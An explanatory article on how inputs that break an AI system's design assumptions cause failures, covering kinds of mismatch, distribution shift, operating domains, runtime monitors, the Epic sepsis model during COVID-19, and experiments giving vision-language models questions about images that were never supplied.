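# Misaligned inputs to AI systems: how data that breaks a system's design assumptions causes failures

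## What counts as a mismatch between an input and a system

An input mismatch occurs when the data given to an AI system conflicts with an assumption that the system's design depends on. Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. Engineers collect examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers fit those examples. The finished model then takes new data and returns an answer, such as a diagnosis or a price forecast. How much to trust that answer depends partly on whether the data is of the right kind, in the right format, reasonably complete, relevant to the question, and about the people or places the designers had in mind. Each of these conditions is a design assumption, even if nobody wrote it down.

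A mismatch is a relation between an input and a system, so nobody can find it by inspecting a file alone. The Bone Age data set contains 12,811 X-rays of children's hands, which researchers use to train models that estimate a child's age. A hand X-ray is the right input for such a model. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) gave images from the same data set to CheXnet, a model that checks chest X-rays for signs of 14 conditions. All of these images were unsuitable for CheXnet because they showed hands rather than chests.

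The phrase "misaligned inputs" has no standard definition, and "misaligned" more often describes an AI system whose goals differ from the ones its designers wanted. Related terms are not settled either. *AI Mismatches* (2025) uses its title phrase for a gap between the performance a team expects from a model and the value or risk the model brings in the real world. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) defines an "ML mismatch" as a problem that arises when data scientists, software engineers or operations staff hold incorrect assumptions about some part of a system. This definition covers computing resources and programming languages as well as data.

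The nearest established account is *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It sorts unexpected failures into three groups. In a failure of robustness, "the system receives abnormal or unexpected inputs that cause it to malfunction". In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what people intended, and in a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control it. The brief's examples are fictional, though most of them draw on real incidents. In one, a windstorm disrupts the sensors at a chemical plant, the control software goes on reading "safe", and poisonous gas escapes through open vents. In another, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, and a power company's software shuts down several plants in response to a nonexistent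 glut of electricity.

CSET's definition fits input mismatch closely but not perfectly. The word "abnormal" implies that the data is at fault, but the simulated figures in the power story were suitable for the debugging exercise that produced them. They became a problem when they reached software designed to assume that the feed described the actual grid. CSET's category also requires a malfunction, while a mismatched input may do no harm. The category is broad, covering both deliberate attacks and the several types of distribution shift, in which the data in use has a different statistical distribution from the training data.

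Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, has a notation that makes the relation exact. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, start from a formula that goes back to Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for assumptions about the surroundings, S for what the machine does, and R for what people require of it. The sign ⊨ means that R holds whenever D and S both hold. If the real surroundings satisfy some D′ instead of D, R may fail even when the machine meets its specification.

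Bennaceur and colleagues use the example of an automatic braking system, which they tested in a simulator to find failures. The car failed to brake properly for some small child pedestrians and in some bad weather. They then ask whether each failure happened within the operating domain, meaning the specified conditions under which the designers intend the system to work. They call failures outside the domain "spurious". Failing to brake for a child would ordinarily count against the system, since children cross roads wherever cars drive. They treat failures in extreme fog as a sign that the designers had not drawn the boundaries of the domain carefully enough.

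### Five kinds of mismatch

The most obvious mismatch is an input of the wrong kind, such as a photograph of a cat given to a system that reads X-rays. Wollek and colleagues consider photographs unrealistic in a hospital, because ordinary cameras are not part of a radiology department's image pipeline. A lung model is more likely to receive a knee X-ray, because staff label X-rays by hand, some patients have images of several body parts on file, and a single mixed-up label can send the wrong image.

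Data can also have the right content in the wrong form. A body temperature of 98.6 is normal in Fahrenheit and impossible in Celsius. A chest X-ray may arrive on its side, or a program may read a text file in the wrong character encoding and garble its accented letters. These mistakes tend to happen when one team hands work over to another. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who assumes that a model can process operational data as it arrives, when the data scientists should have supplied their data preparation code with the model.

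Data can also be missing or degraded, as when a field is blank, a lens is scratched or a sensor is failing. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores the risk to children named in calls to its child-welfare hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a period when database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. A blank would have been visible, but zero is an ordinary value in a field that counts past events, so the tool calculated and displayed scores as usual. Most of the displayed scores were equal or very close to the correct ones, which is a good reason for distinguishing a mismatch from an error.

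Flawless data can still be a mismatch if the people or conditions fall outside the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider supplies it for. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a driver-assistance system designed to operate only on freeways, in daylight and good weather. Sharp, well-exposed footage of a city street is a mismatch for that system.

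Finally, someone may use valid data with a system that was not designed to answer their question. A consumer electrocardiogram (ECG) device that checks for an irregular heartbeat cannot show whether a user with chest pain is having a heart attack. Testing the recording would not reveal this mismatch, because the recording is valid.

Some mismatches fit more than one kind. In Allegheny County, for example, zeros replaced information that the queries had failed to fetch, and they looked like valid numbers when they reached the model.

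General-purpose language models accept almost any text, so mismatches arise from the content of the input rather than its format. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists several failures that begin in the input. A user gives an incomplete instruction, and the model settles on one interpretation without asking for clarification. A long conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, and the earliest instructions drop out. The subject may be a specialised field unlike most of the training data, or two instructions may conflict. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025) sets out a similar scheme for vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Its faulty questions contain unclear wording, incomplete or contradictory conditions, or misleading steps of reasoning. These cases break the design assumption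 that the question makes sense and that the user has supplied the information needed to answer it.

### Written and unwritten assumptions

Some design assumptions are written down. A manual may restrict a device to adults, a file specification may fix the units, and a safety document may define the operating domain. Engineers can enforce many of these assumptions through input validation, which checks data against explicit rules before the model uses it and rejects, repairs or flags whatever fails. For example, a rule that body temperature must lie between 30 and 45 degrees would stop the Fahrenheit reading.

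Many design assumptions are never written down, and machine learning adds more of them. In traditional engineering, each component has a written description of what it should do. The National Academies point out that for a component that learns from data, the specification is a set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete, and designers have to assume that an input between known examples should get an answer between the known answers. For example, the only indication in a training set of chest X-rays that the model is for chests is the absence of other body parts, such as knees.

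*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 machine-learning practitioners about how they deal with assumptions. The paper treats an assumption as a premise that supports a conclusion, an idea from informal logic, the study of everyday argument. For the X-ray model, the premise is "this image shows a chest" and the conclusion is "this score tells us something about the patient's lungs". If the premise is false, the conclusion loses its support, though it may still be true by luck. The interviews suggest that practitioners often deal with assumptions only in reaction to events and record them vaguely. The researchers chose a small sample for relevant experience, so the interviews don't measure how common these habits are.

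Evidence from Lewis and colleagues also supports this. Their 20 interviews produced 140 examples of mismatch, and 31% of the gaps in information about raw data concerned the lack of a data dictionary, the document that explains what each field contains and what a blank or null value means. But they counted an example only if better sharing of information would have prevented it, so the study shows what information people fail to share but not what proportion of all mismatches this causes.

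Tests can miss an unwritten assumption if they rely on it too. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) analyses 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that runs on language models and classes four of them as "design-assumption mismatches". In one, a component looked for a configuration file in three places, but the live system kept the file in a fourth, so the component switched to an unfiltered mode for five days. The tests passed throughout because the test files followed the same wrong layout. Wu designed and operates the system and classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The counts describe a single installation, though the same kind of failure could plausibly occur elsewhere.

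### Accidents and attacks

An adversarial input is one that an attacker designs to cause an error. Arnold and Toner cite a well-known experiment in which researchers stuck a few small stickers on stop signs, causing state-of-the-art vision systems to ignore the signs. Here, "input mismatch" refers only to accidental mismatches, which no one designs to cause an error.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, divides failures by cause into intentional and unintentional ones, so inputs that look much alike can fall into different categories. An attacker can add carefully chosen noise to an X-ray to flip the prediction from normal to abnormal, which is a perturbation attack. This takes no more access to the system than submitting a genuine image. An image that is noisy because of ordinary wear or poor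 conditions is instead a "common corruption", as are tilted and zoomed images.

Intent matters for defence because an attacker can keep trying inputs until one gets past the check, whereas engineers can estimate how often a type of sensor fails and test a system against the typical results. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accordingly lists adversarial inputs separately from operating conditions that differ from those in training. For language models, Vinay similarly separates ambiguous prompts from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions inside text that the model will process. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) instead groups invalid, noisy and adversarial inputs, along with natural variation such as unfamiliar accents, as out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a distribution different from that of the training data. That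 grouping is useful for assessing whether a system stays robust, but less useful for investigating what went wrong.

### Why the failure is often silent

Software that receives bad data sometimes crashes, which helps engineers find and repair the fault. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, calls such failures loud because they produce error codes and set off alerts. A silent failure returns a success code and passes every standard health check, but the content is wrong. Input mismatches often cause silent failures, and for image classifiers the reason is simple arithmetic.

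Before CheXnet processes an image, a preparation step resizes it to 256 by 256 pixels and rescales its values. After that step a cat is a grid of numbers of just the size that the model expects, and the calculation runs to the end without complaint. The model produces a raw score for each label on its list. In a standard classifier, though not in CheXnet, a function called softmax then converts the scores into percentages. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) gives the formula, which in words is:

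share of a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Here e is about 2.718. Suppose a classifier has three permitted labels, pneumonia, collapsed lung and healthy, and gives the cat image scores of 4, 1 and 0. Then e⁴ is about 54.6, e¹ is about 2.7 and e⁰ is 1, for a total of about 58.3. Dividing each number by the total gives roughly 94%, 5% and 2% (the sum is 101% because of rounding), so the screen shows "pneumonia, 94%".

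Softmax always divides 100% among the permitted labels, so the 94% compares pneumonia with the other two labels and doesn't show whether any of the three applies. *Radial Prediction Layer* calls the underlying condition the closed-world assumption: every input belongs to one of the predefined classes. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a paper on radio signals, likewise objects that forcing the shares to add up to one is reasonable only if the classes cover every possibility. Subtracting 10 from each score, to give −6, −9 and −10, leaves the percentages exactly the same because the common factor cancels. The display is therefore the same whether the evidence for all three labels is weak or strong.

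A minimum-confidence rule will not reject every strange input, because such inputs do not always split the percentages evenly. The cat in the example would pass most such rules. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a threshold on softmax probability helps somewhat but does not solve the problem of "fooling" images, which draw confident answers while showing nothing recognisable. Adding an "other" label does not solve the problem either, because no one can train on examples of every unknown object.

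Softmax is only part of the explanation. CheXnet scores each condition separately with the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), so the results need not add up to a fixed total. With scores of −6, −9 and −10, every label would come out below 0.3%, so a model of this type can reject all of them. Yet Wollek and colleagues report that CheXnet, with no additional detection step, classified all the non-chest X-rays in their tests as showing lung disease. They suspect this happened because a model trained only on chest X-rays gives overconfident answers about other images.

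Systems that write text can make a mismatch harder to notice. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging fault saved a web error page among the source material for a news digest. A language model then turned the error messages into an industry analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system delivered it to the user as a routine item. Wu estimates that people caught about 70% of the silent failures in the study by reading the output and noticing something odd. The study excluded failures that were immediately apparent, so it cannot be used to estimate how often bad inputs cause silent failures.

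Designers who do not want to rely on an alert reader can add a runtime monitor, which checks the model's inputs, internal states or outputs during use and rejects cases it classifies as unsafe. A monitor can catch mismatches that no written rule covers, but engineers can estimate its accuracy only on strange inputs they already have. The estimate holds only if future strange inputs resemble those, and the National Academies note that nobody can test this design assumption before deployment.

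## Where the line with distribution shift falls

The theory of distribution shift describes what happens when the data a system receives in use stop resembling its training data, and many researchers would classify every input mismatch as a case of it. A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs. Let x be an input, such as an X-ray, and y the right answer, such as "pneumonia". The training data follow a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every pairing of input and answer. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in that joint distribution between two sources of data.

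### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

One can take the joint distribution apart in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort the main types of shift by which of four distributions change. P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y) is how common each answer is. P(y|x) is the chance of each answer given a particular input, and P(x|y) is how common each input is among cases with the same answer.

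In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become common, but what counts as a pedestrian does not change. In label shift, also known as prior probability shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. González and colleagues imagine a model that is trained to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 9 and then has to process binary numbers. The digits 2 to 9 no longer appear, but the zeros and ones look the same as before. In concept drift, or concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that radiologists might have labelled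 bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Label shift usually changes P(y|x) too, so the types are less separate than their definitions suggest. Suppose a spot appears on the retinas of 80% of people with an eye disease and 5% of people without it. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, a patient with the spot has a 64% chance of having it (0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045)). If the clinic starts serving a population in which only 2% have the disease, that chance drops to about 25% (0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.049)), even though neither the spot nor the disease has changed. To separate the two types, "concept drift" here means that P(y|x) has changed for some reason other than a new mix of answers.

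Covariate shift and label shift can also coincide. González and colleagues describe two classes whose inputs never overlap. If one class becomes more common, P(x) and P(y) both change while P(y|x) and P(x|y) stay the same, which satisfies both definitions. To separate the two, they require that P(x|y) change in covariate shift. Terminology also varies. They list half a dozen other names for prior probability shift, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that researchers who work on continuous streams of data commonly call any change "concept drift". The same paper describes a form of concept shift that no check on inputs alone could find, because the inputs, with their labels ignored, have the same distribution before and after.

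### Domain, training data and model scope

All these definitions compare one body of data with another. They don't cover what the designers intended the system to handle or whether a given answer is right. Those are separate matters, and recent work on safety monitors defines a set of inputs for each.

The operating domain contains every input that meets the specified conditions of use. The in-distribution set contains the inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. The model scope contains the inputs that a particular model gets right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write the model scope as

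D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where X is the set of all possible inputs for the task, f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. A second model, with other weights, would probably have a different scope even if it learned from the same data.

An invented example shows that inputs outside the training distribution, inputs that break the specification and inputs the model gets wrong are different sets. A clinic uses a model to screen photographs of the retina for a disease. The specification allows upright photographs of patients aged 18 or over, taken with any of three makes of camera in bright or dim light. The training photographs came from only two of the makes. The clinic then buys a camera of the third make. Its pictures have a different colour balance, so they lie outside the training distribution, but they meet the specification and the model may well classify them correctly.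 The training data also includes a photograph of a ten-year-old, recorded under a wrong date of birth. When the clinic photographs the same child again, the new picture closely resembles a training example but breaks the age rule. Finally, the model misclassifies an ordinary photograph of an adult, taken with a familiar camera in good light, although it meets the specification and resembles the training data.

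| Photograph | Operating domain | Training distribution | Model scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, third make of camera, right answer | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Child like one in the training data, right answer | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Ordinary adult photograph, wrong answer | Inside | Inside | Outside |

Only the child's photograph is an input mismatch under the written rules, and comparing it with the training data would not reveal the mismatch.

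The child's photograph has a real counterpart on a much larger scale. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, worked with a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating domain included a cone of permitted positions and angles. For instance, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with its wings tilted by no more than 10 degrees. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the public training set, about 64%, fell inside this cone. They deleted the rest before training, because otherwise more than a third of the training data would have shown conditions in which the system was not meant to operate.

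Dario and colleagues state that the domain and the training distribution are in theory unrelated. In their diagram, they nevertheless draw the training distribution inside the domain, because safety authorities recommend specifying the domain first and then collecting data to represent it. They also draw the model scope inside the domain, reasoning that inputs from outside the domain should never reach the model, however it would handle them. The nesting shows good practice, and actual practice may differ, as the runway images illustrate.

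### Shift without mismatch, and the reverse

The eye clinic can suffer a damaging shift without receiving a single unsuitable photograph. Suppose the model is right on 95% of bright images and 70% of dim ones, and that 5% of images are dim. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.75%

The clinic then opens evening sessions in a badly lit room, and the dim share rises to 30%:

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% = 87.5%

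The error rate has doubled, from 6.25% to 12.5%. But the specification allows dim images, the training data included some, and the model's accuracy on each kind of image has not changed. If the dim images show the same mix of eyes as before, this is a plain case of covariate shift.

Covariate shift can do harm even though the right answer for each input stays the same. *Shift Happens* explains that a classifier can underperform after such a shift unless it is Bayes-optimal, meaning it gives the best possible answer to every input. A real model is less accurate on some inputs than it could be. If dim images were rare in training, errors on them added little to the total loss, so training may not have removed them. Even a Bayes-optimal model would lose accuracy if dim images carried less information, but no other model could do better. The remedy is better lighting or more dim images in training.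 Rejecting dim images would turn away 30% of patients whom the system is specified to serve.

Now let one photograph in 100,000 arrive sideways, because a technician has mounted a camera wrongly for one patient. The specification requires upright images, so this is a mismatch. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) has a formula for such a case, in which the data in use are a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs:

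D_α = (1 − α) · D_in + α · D_out

Here α, the foreign share, is 0.00001, so no proportion the clinic could measure, such as the share of dim images, diseased eyes or right answers, can change by more than 0.00001. If the model got every sideways image wrong, a patient's disease could go undetected, but overall accuracy would fall only from 93.75% to about 93.749%. An auditor who drew 10,000 photographs at random would have roughly a 90% chance of seeing no sideways images.

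A real study of retinal photographs separated the two problems in much the same way. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* used 186,266 images from 44,135 patients in California, and included only those that people had judged to be of at least adequate quality. People judge quality one image at a time, whereas the shifts the researchers then tried to detect are differences between groups of images. If one photograph in 100,000 were sideways, a collection of that size would contain about two.

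### The Epic sepsis model during COVID-19

Real cases are harder to sort than invented clinics. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, provides US hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version, from 2018, was a regression with static coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Each item in the record therefore carried the same weight in the score at every hospital and in every month.

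In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts across four health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients triggered an alert on an average day, or 9%. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did, or 21%. Alerts had risen by 43% while the number of patients had fallen by 35%.

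Emptier wards explain some of the change in the percentage. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who stayed away were presumably healthier than average. If none of them would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would come to about 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients whose records looked more like sepsis than the usual patient's. Wong and colleagues note that the patients in hospital were sicker on average. They did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell from their counts how many of the extra alerts were false.

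*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, is less guarded. It calls the alerts "spurious" and attributes them to dataset shift, which had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". One of its authors chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off, so the judgement is first-hand, but the letter gives no figures for false alerts. The paper with the data, published four months later, says only that the increase "could have resulted from dataset shift". Karandeep Singh signed both.

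It is also not obvious which type of shift this would be. The letter mentions changes in patients' demographic characteristics, P(x), and in what a fever indicates, P(y|x). The answer depends partly on what x contains. If the record holds a temperature but no virus test, the same record indicated something different in the spring of 2020. If it also held a test result, a fever without the virus might have indicated the same thing as before, and only the proportions of patients with and without the virus would have changed.

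*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and found that the model was already performing poorly before the pandemic. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), and its area under the curve was 0.63. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen stay with sepsis above one without, so random guessing would give 0.5. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with a second version, which each of the four health systems in the study had tuned on its own past patients. The area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites for the old version, and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. The score at which the new model caught 60% of cases ranged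 from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so the same score can mean different things at different sites even after local tuning. Epic had also changed the type of model and other features, so the improvement can't be attributed to local tuning alone. More than 100 organisations still used the old version in August 2025.

The pandemic certainly shifted the patient population, but whether a COVID-19 patient's record was a mismatched input depends on how much weight one gives to an unwritten assumption. The record held genuine measurements in the proper fields, and it came from a patient in a hospital that used the model as intended. No specification from 2018 could have excluded a disease that nobody had yet seen. But the pandemic may have broken the assumption that a feverish inpatient with failing organs probably has a bacterial infection. Wong and colleagues observe that many hospitals' procedures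 for responding to sepsis assume the bacterial kind, and might not suit COVID-19 patients even if the alerts were accurate. On that reading, the records were still suitable for the model's calculation but not for how hospitals used the result.

### Is every mismatch a shift?

Many medical researchers would not separate misaligned inputs from distribution shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* uses "mismatch" and "dataset shift" as synonyms. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* counts it as distributional shift when a trained system is used on a kind of patient that its makers did not anticipate. Finlayson and colleagues' checklist of causes includes new scanners, a switch to a different set of diagnosis codes, and software updates that change what a field means without notice. Hodge and colleagues even list a confusion of units as a cause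 of covariate shift, with one piece of software assuming Celsius and the rest of the system Fahrenheit.

This habit has a respectable argument behind it. If the original data source would almost never have produced an input, the input must have come from another source, and a change of source is a change of distribution. The same theory then covers fog, unfamiliar patients and miswired thermometers.

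The units example, however, fits poorly with the theory it is meant to illustrate. Suppose a model for road maintenance estimates the chance of ice from the air temperature. In training, readings were in Celsius, so 30 meant a hot day and no ice. If the sensor starts reporting in Fahrenheit, 30 means about −1 °C, and ice is likely. The same reading now has a different right answer, so P(y|x) has changed, and by Hodge and colleagues' own definition this cannot be covariate shift. It fits concept drift instead, although nothing about weather or ice has changed. Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, would be a laborious way to correct a unit, and it would do little good if half the sensors still reported in Celsius. The engineer needs to know what broke and cannot learn that from the name of the shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement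 Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of the label "out-of-distribution" for systems that learn by trial and reward. The label does not specify whether the starting conditions, the sensors, the workings of the environment or the rewards have changed.

Nobody can say where a training distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step and recorded an image classifier's accuracy. It fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no clear step at which the photographs left the distribution. They cite research showing that, for data as complex as images, even ordinary test pictures almost never lie geometrically between the training examples, and they conclude that only the training examples themselves are indisputably in-distribution. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, defines in-distribution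 data as "the samples and semantic meaning implied by the training set", and adds that the set can have holes, such as a missing breed of dog. This definition leaves the boundary unclear, because a dog of that breed belongs with the other dogs by meaning but falls in a hole by its position among the training examples.

Under one definition from Guérin and colleagues, a set of images is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user has set. With a threshold of 90%, the eye clinic's daytime mixture, at 93.75% accuracy, is in-distribution, and the mixture with evening sessions, at 87.5%, is out-of-distribution. The definition works well for shift because it applies to collections of images. It does not apply to a single image, as Guérin and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot classify the sideways photograph.

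In the mixture formula, each input has a hidden label that records only whether it came from D_in or D_out. A defender of the broad view could use this label to call a single photograph foreign, but the label doesn't show whether the photograph suits the system. If one training photograph in 100,000 was also sideways, then D_in already contains sideways photographs, and a new one is still unsuitable even though the distribution has not shifted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that an outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution and need not indicate a shift.

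The broad view is right about many cases. A mismatch that affects every input, such as a permanent change of units, shifts the distribution, and statistics on the incoming data are a sensible way to detect it. The view fails when the mismatch is rare or was in the training data from the start.

### Defining mismatch by the specification

Safety engineers tend to start from the document that defines a system's inputs rather than from the data. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires a system's architecture to ensure that each input to a learned component is consistent with both the defined input space ("in-ODD") and the intended function ("in-distribution"). Hodge and colleagues also distinguish inputs outside the domain from inputs outside the model. A Chinese road sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the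 domain, but the model may still fail on it because it appeared in only a few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how the engineers set up the training.

A major advantage of this approach is that it can be applied to one input at a time. A rule that patients must be at least 18 excludes the child's photograph no matter how many children the training data contain. The approach also makes clear who is responsible. The clinic has broken the rules if it photographs a child, but if the model fails on the third make of camera, the supplier is at fault for approving a camera it should have tested.

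The specification can be wrong. If the system gets every photograph from the third camera wrong, a strict reading of the specification would still find no mismatch, because the manual allows that camera. Engineers who want a complete specification also face a circular problem. Dario and colleagues observe that people mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the operating domain well and want a system that can learn from examples instead. The term "operating domain" can mean anything from the ideal conditions of use to whatever engineers manage to write down.

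One response is to derive the specification from the data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a mathematical procedure that derives the domain solely from recorded conditions, by measuring how close a new condition is to them. This can capture dependencies between conditions that no engineer would think to list. But if the domain is the region near the data, then "outside the domain" means little more than "unlike the data", and the specification is no longer distinct from the statistics of the data. The child's photograph would widen such a domain instead of falling outside it. The procedure runs automatically only after people have supplied documented inputs for safety assurance, so it still depends on some human judgement about the data, and a case like the child's would depend entirely on that judgement.

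Unwritten assumptions are a harder problem. Mismatch, as used here, covers only assumptions that a single input can break. One sideways photograph breaks the assumption that photographs are upright, but no single dim photograph can break the assumption that 5% of photographs are dim. Without this restriction, every distribution shift would count as a mismatch, because developers commonly assume, as Hodge and colleagues note, that training data and run-time data come from the same distribution. Under the restriction, the evening sessions at the eye clinic are a shift, while the COVID-19 records can still count as mismatches because each of them could separately contradict the idea that fever points to bacteria.

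This approach is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. Hodge and colleagues point out that for a car able to drive itself anywhere, the operating domain is the whole world, so nothing can fall outside it. Much the same is true of a language model that accepts questions on any subject. The National Academies add that engineers cannot feasibly scale up existing verification methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large models that underlie such systems. Without those guarantees, engineers cannot use a verified list of inputs that the model handles safely in place of an operating domain.

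The objection holds if a domain is defined by subject matter. It is weaker against the assumption that users supply what a question needs, since even a model with a broad range can't reliably summarize a contract with half its pages missing. A product built on a general model also has an intended domain. For example, a pharmacy's assistant for adult customers has an intended purpose, even if the underlying model does not.

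### Counting only errors

Guérin and colleagues would drop the argument about boundaries. They say a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong answers, and being out-of-distribution is only a proxy for being wrong. Models often generalise, so a monitor that rejects every photograph from the third camera discards correct answers and makes the system less available. Models also err on familiar inputs, so a monitor that accepts whatever resembles the training data lets those errors through. Guérin and colleagues see no reason to evaluate monitors on anything other than model scope, the set of inputs a model answers correctly. For a given model and a given truth, each input is either in scope or out of it, and researchers with labelled test data can compute which.

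This is a persuasive standard for evaluating monitors, but it works less well as an account of what makes an input unsuitable, because a model can be right by luck. If the eye model answers "healthy" to every sideways photograph, and 10% of patients have the disease, then nine in ten of those photographs count as inside the model scope. The tenth does not, although the same fault affected all ten and the model extracted nothing useful from any of them. Whether a photograph is suitable should not depend on whether the patient is ill. The same problem arose outside the laboratory in Allegheny County, where child-welfare scores mostly came out right or nearly right when false zeros replaced real records.

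People may also disagree about the truth that the definition relies on. After the Michigan study of the sepsis model appeared, the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quoted a team member as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes. The same patient record, with the same score, could therefore lie inside the model scope by Epic's definition and outside it by the hospital's. For a request such as "draft a letter to my landlord", there is no single Ω(x) to compare the output with.

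The most practical objection is that nobody knows at run time whether an answer is correct. If the clinic already knew which patients had the disease, it would not need the model. Dario and colleagues therefore call the definition "purely theoretical", even though they build their third kind of monitor around it. Any working monitor has to rely on a substitute for correctness, and Li and colleagues argue that the usual substitutes measure other things. Some detectors check whether the model's internal features look unusual, and others check whether the model is uncertain about which label to choose. A classifier for cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

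*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different substitute, again for runway images. It breaks the network's internal representation into components and sorts these into "content", such as runway edges and markings, and "style", such as haze or colour. An input counts as out of scope if the network has not found enough of the features that the task needs. This changes what the term means, because an input could now be in scope even if the network found all the runway's features but misplaced a corner, and out of scope even if the network happened to answer correctly. The advantage of this definition is that software can check it during flight. Software can also check a rule that photographs must be upright during flight, and can do so before the model runs.

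## Experiments that give models missing, invalid or wrongly prepared data

Researchers can test how a broken assumption affects a model by deliberately violating it. Many recent experiments use vision-language models, because an image is easy to remove and a model that writes text could reply that the image is missing. Researchers start with a question and an image that belong together, change one thing and compare the answers. They may remove the image, replace it with an unsuitable one, or keep it and change the software that prepares it or the wording of the prompt.

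### Questions about images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put together 200 questions about images and sent them to models without attaching any images. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and skin lesions to licence plates, birds and floor plans. One question is about the type of fracture visible in a chest X-ray. The researchers did not tell the models that the images were missing. If a question could make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

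GPT-5, also one of the models tested, then checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The "mirage rate" is the share of responses that did neither. This rule is lenient in that a response describing a nonexistent fracture would not count if it added "possibly".

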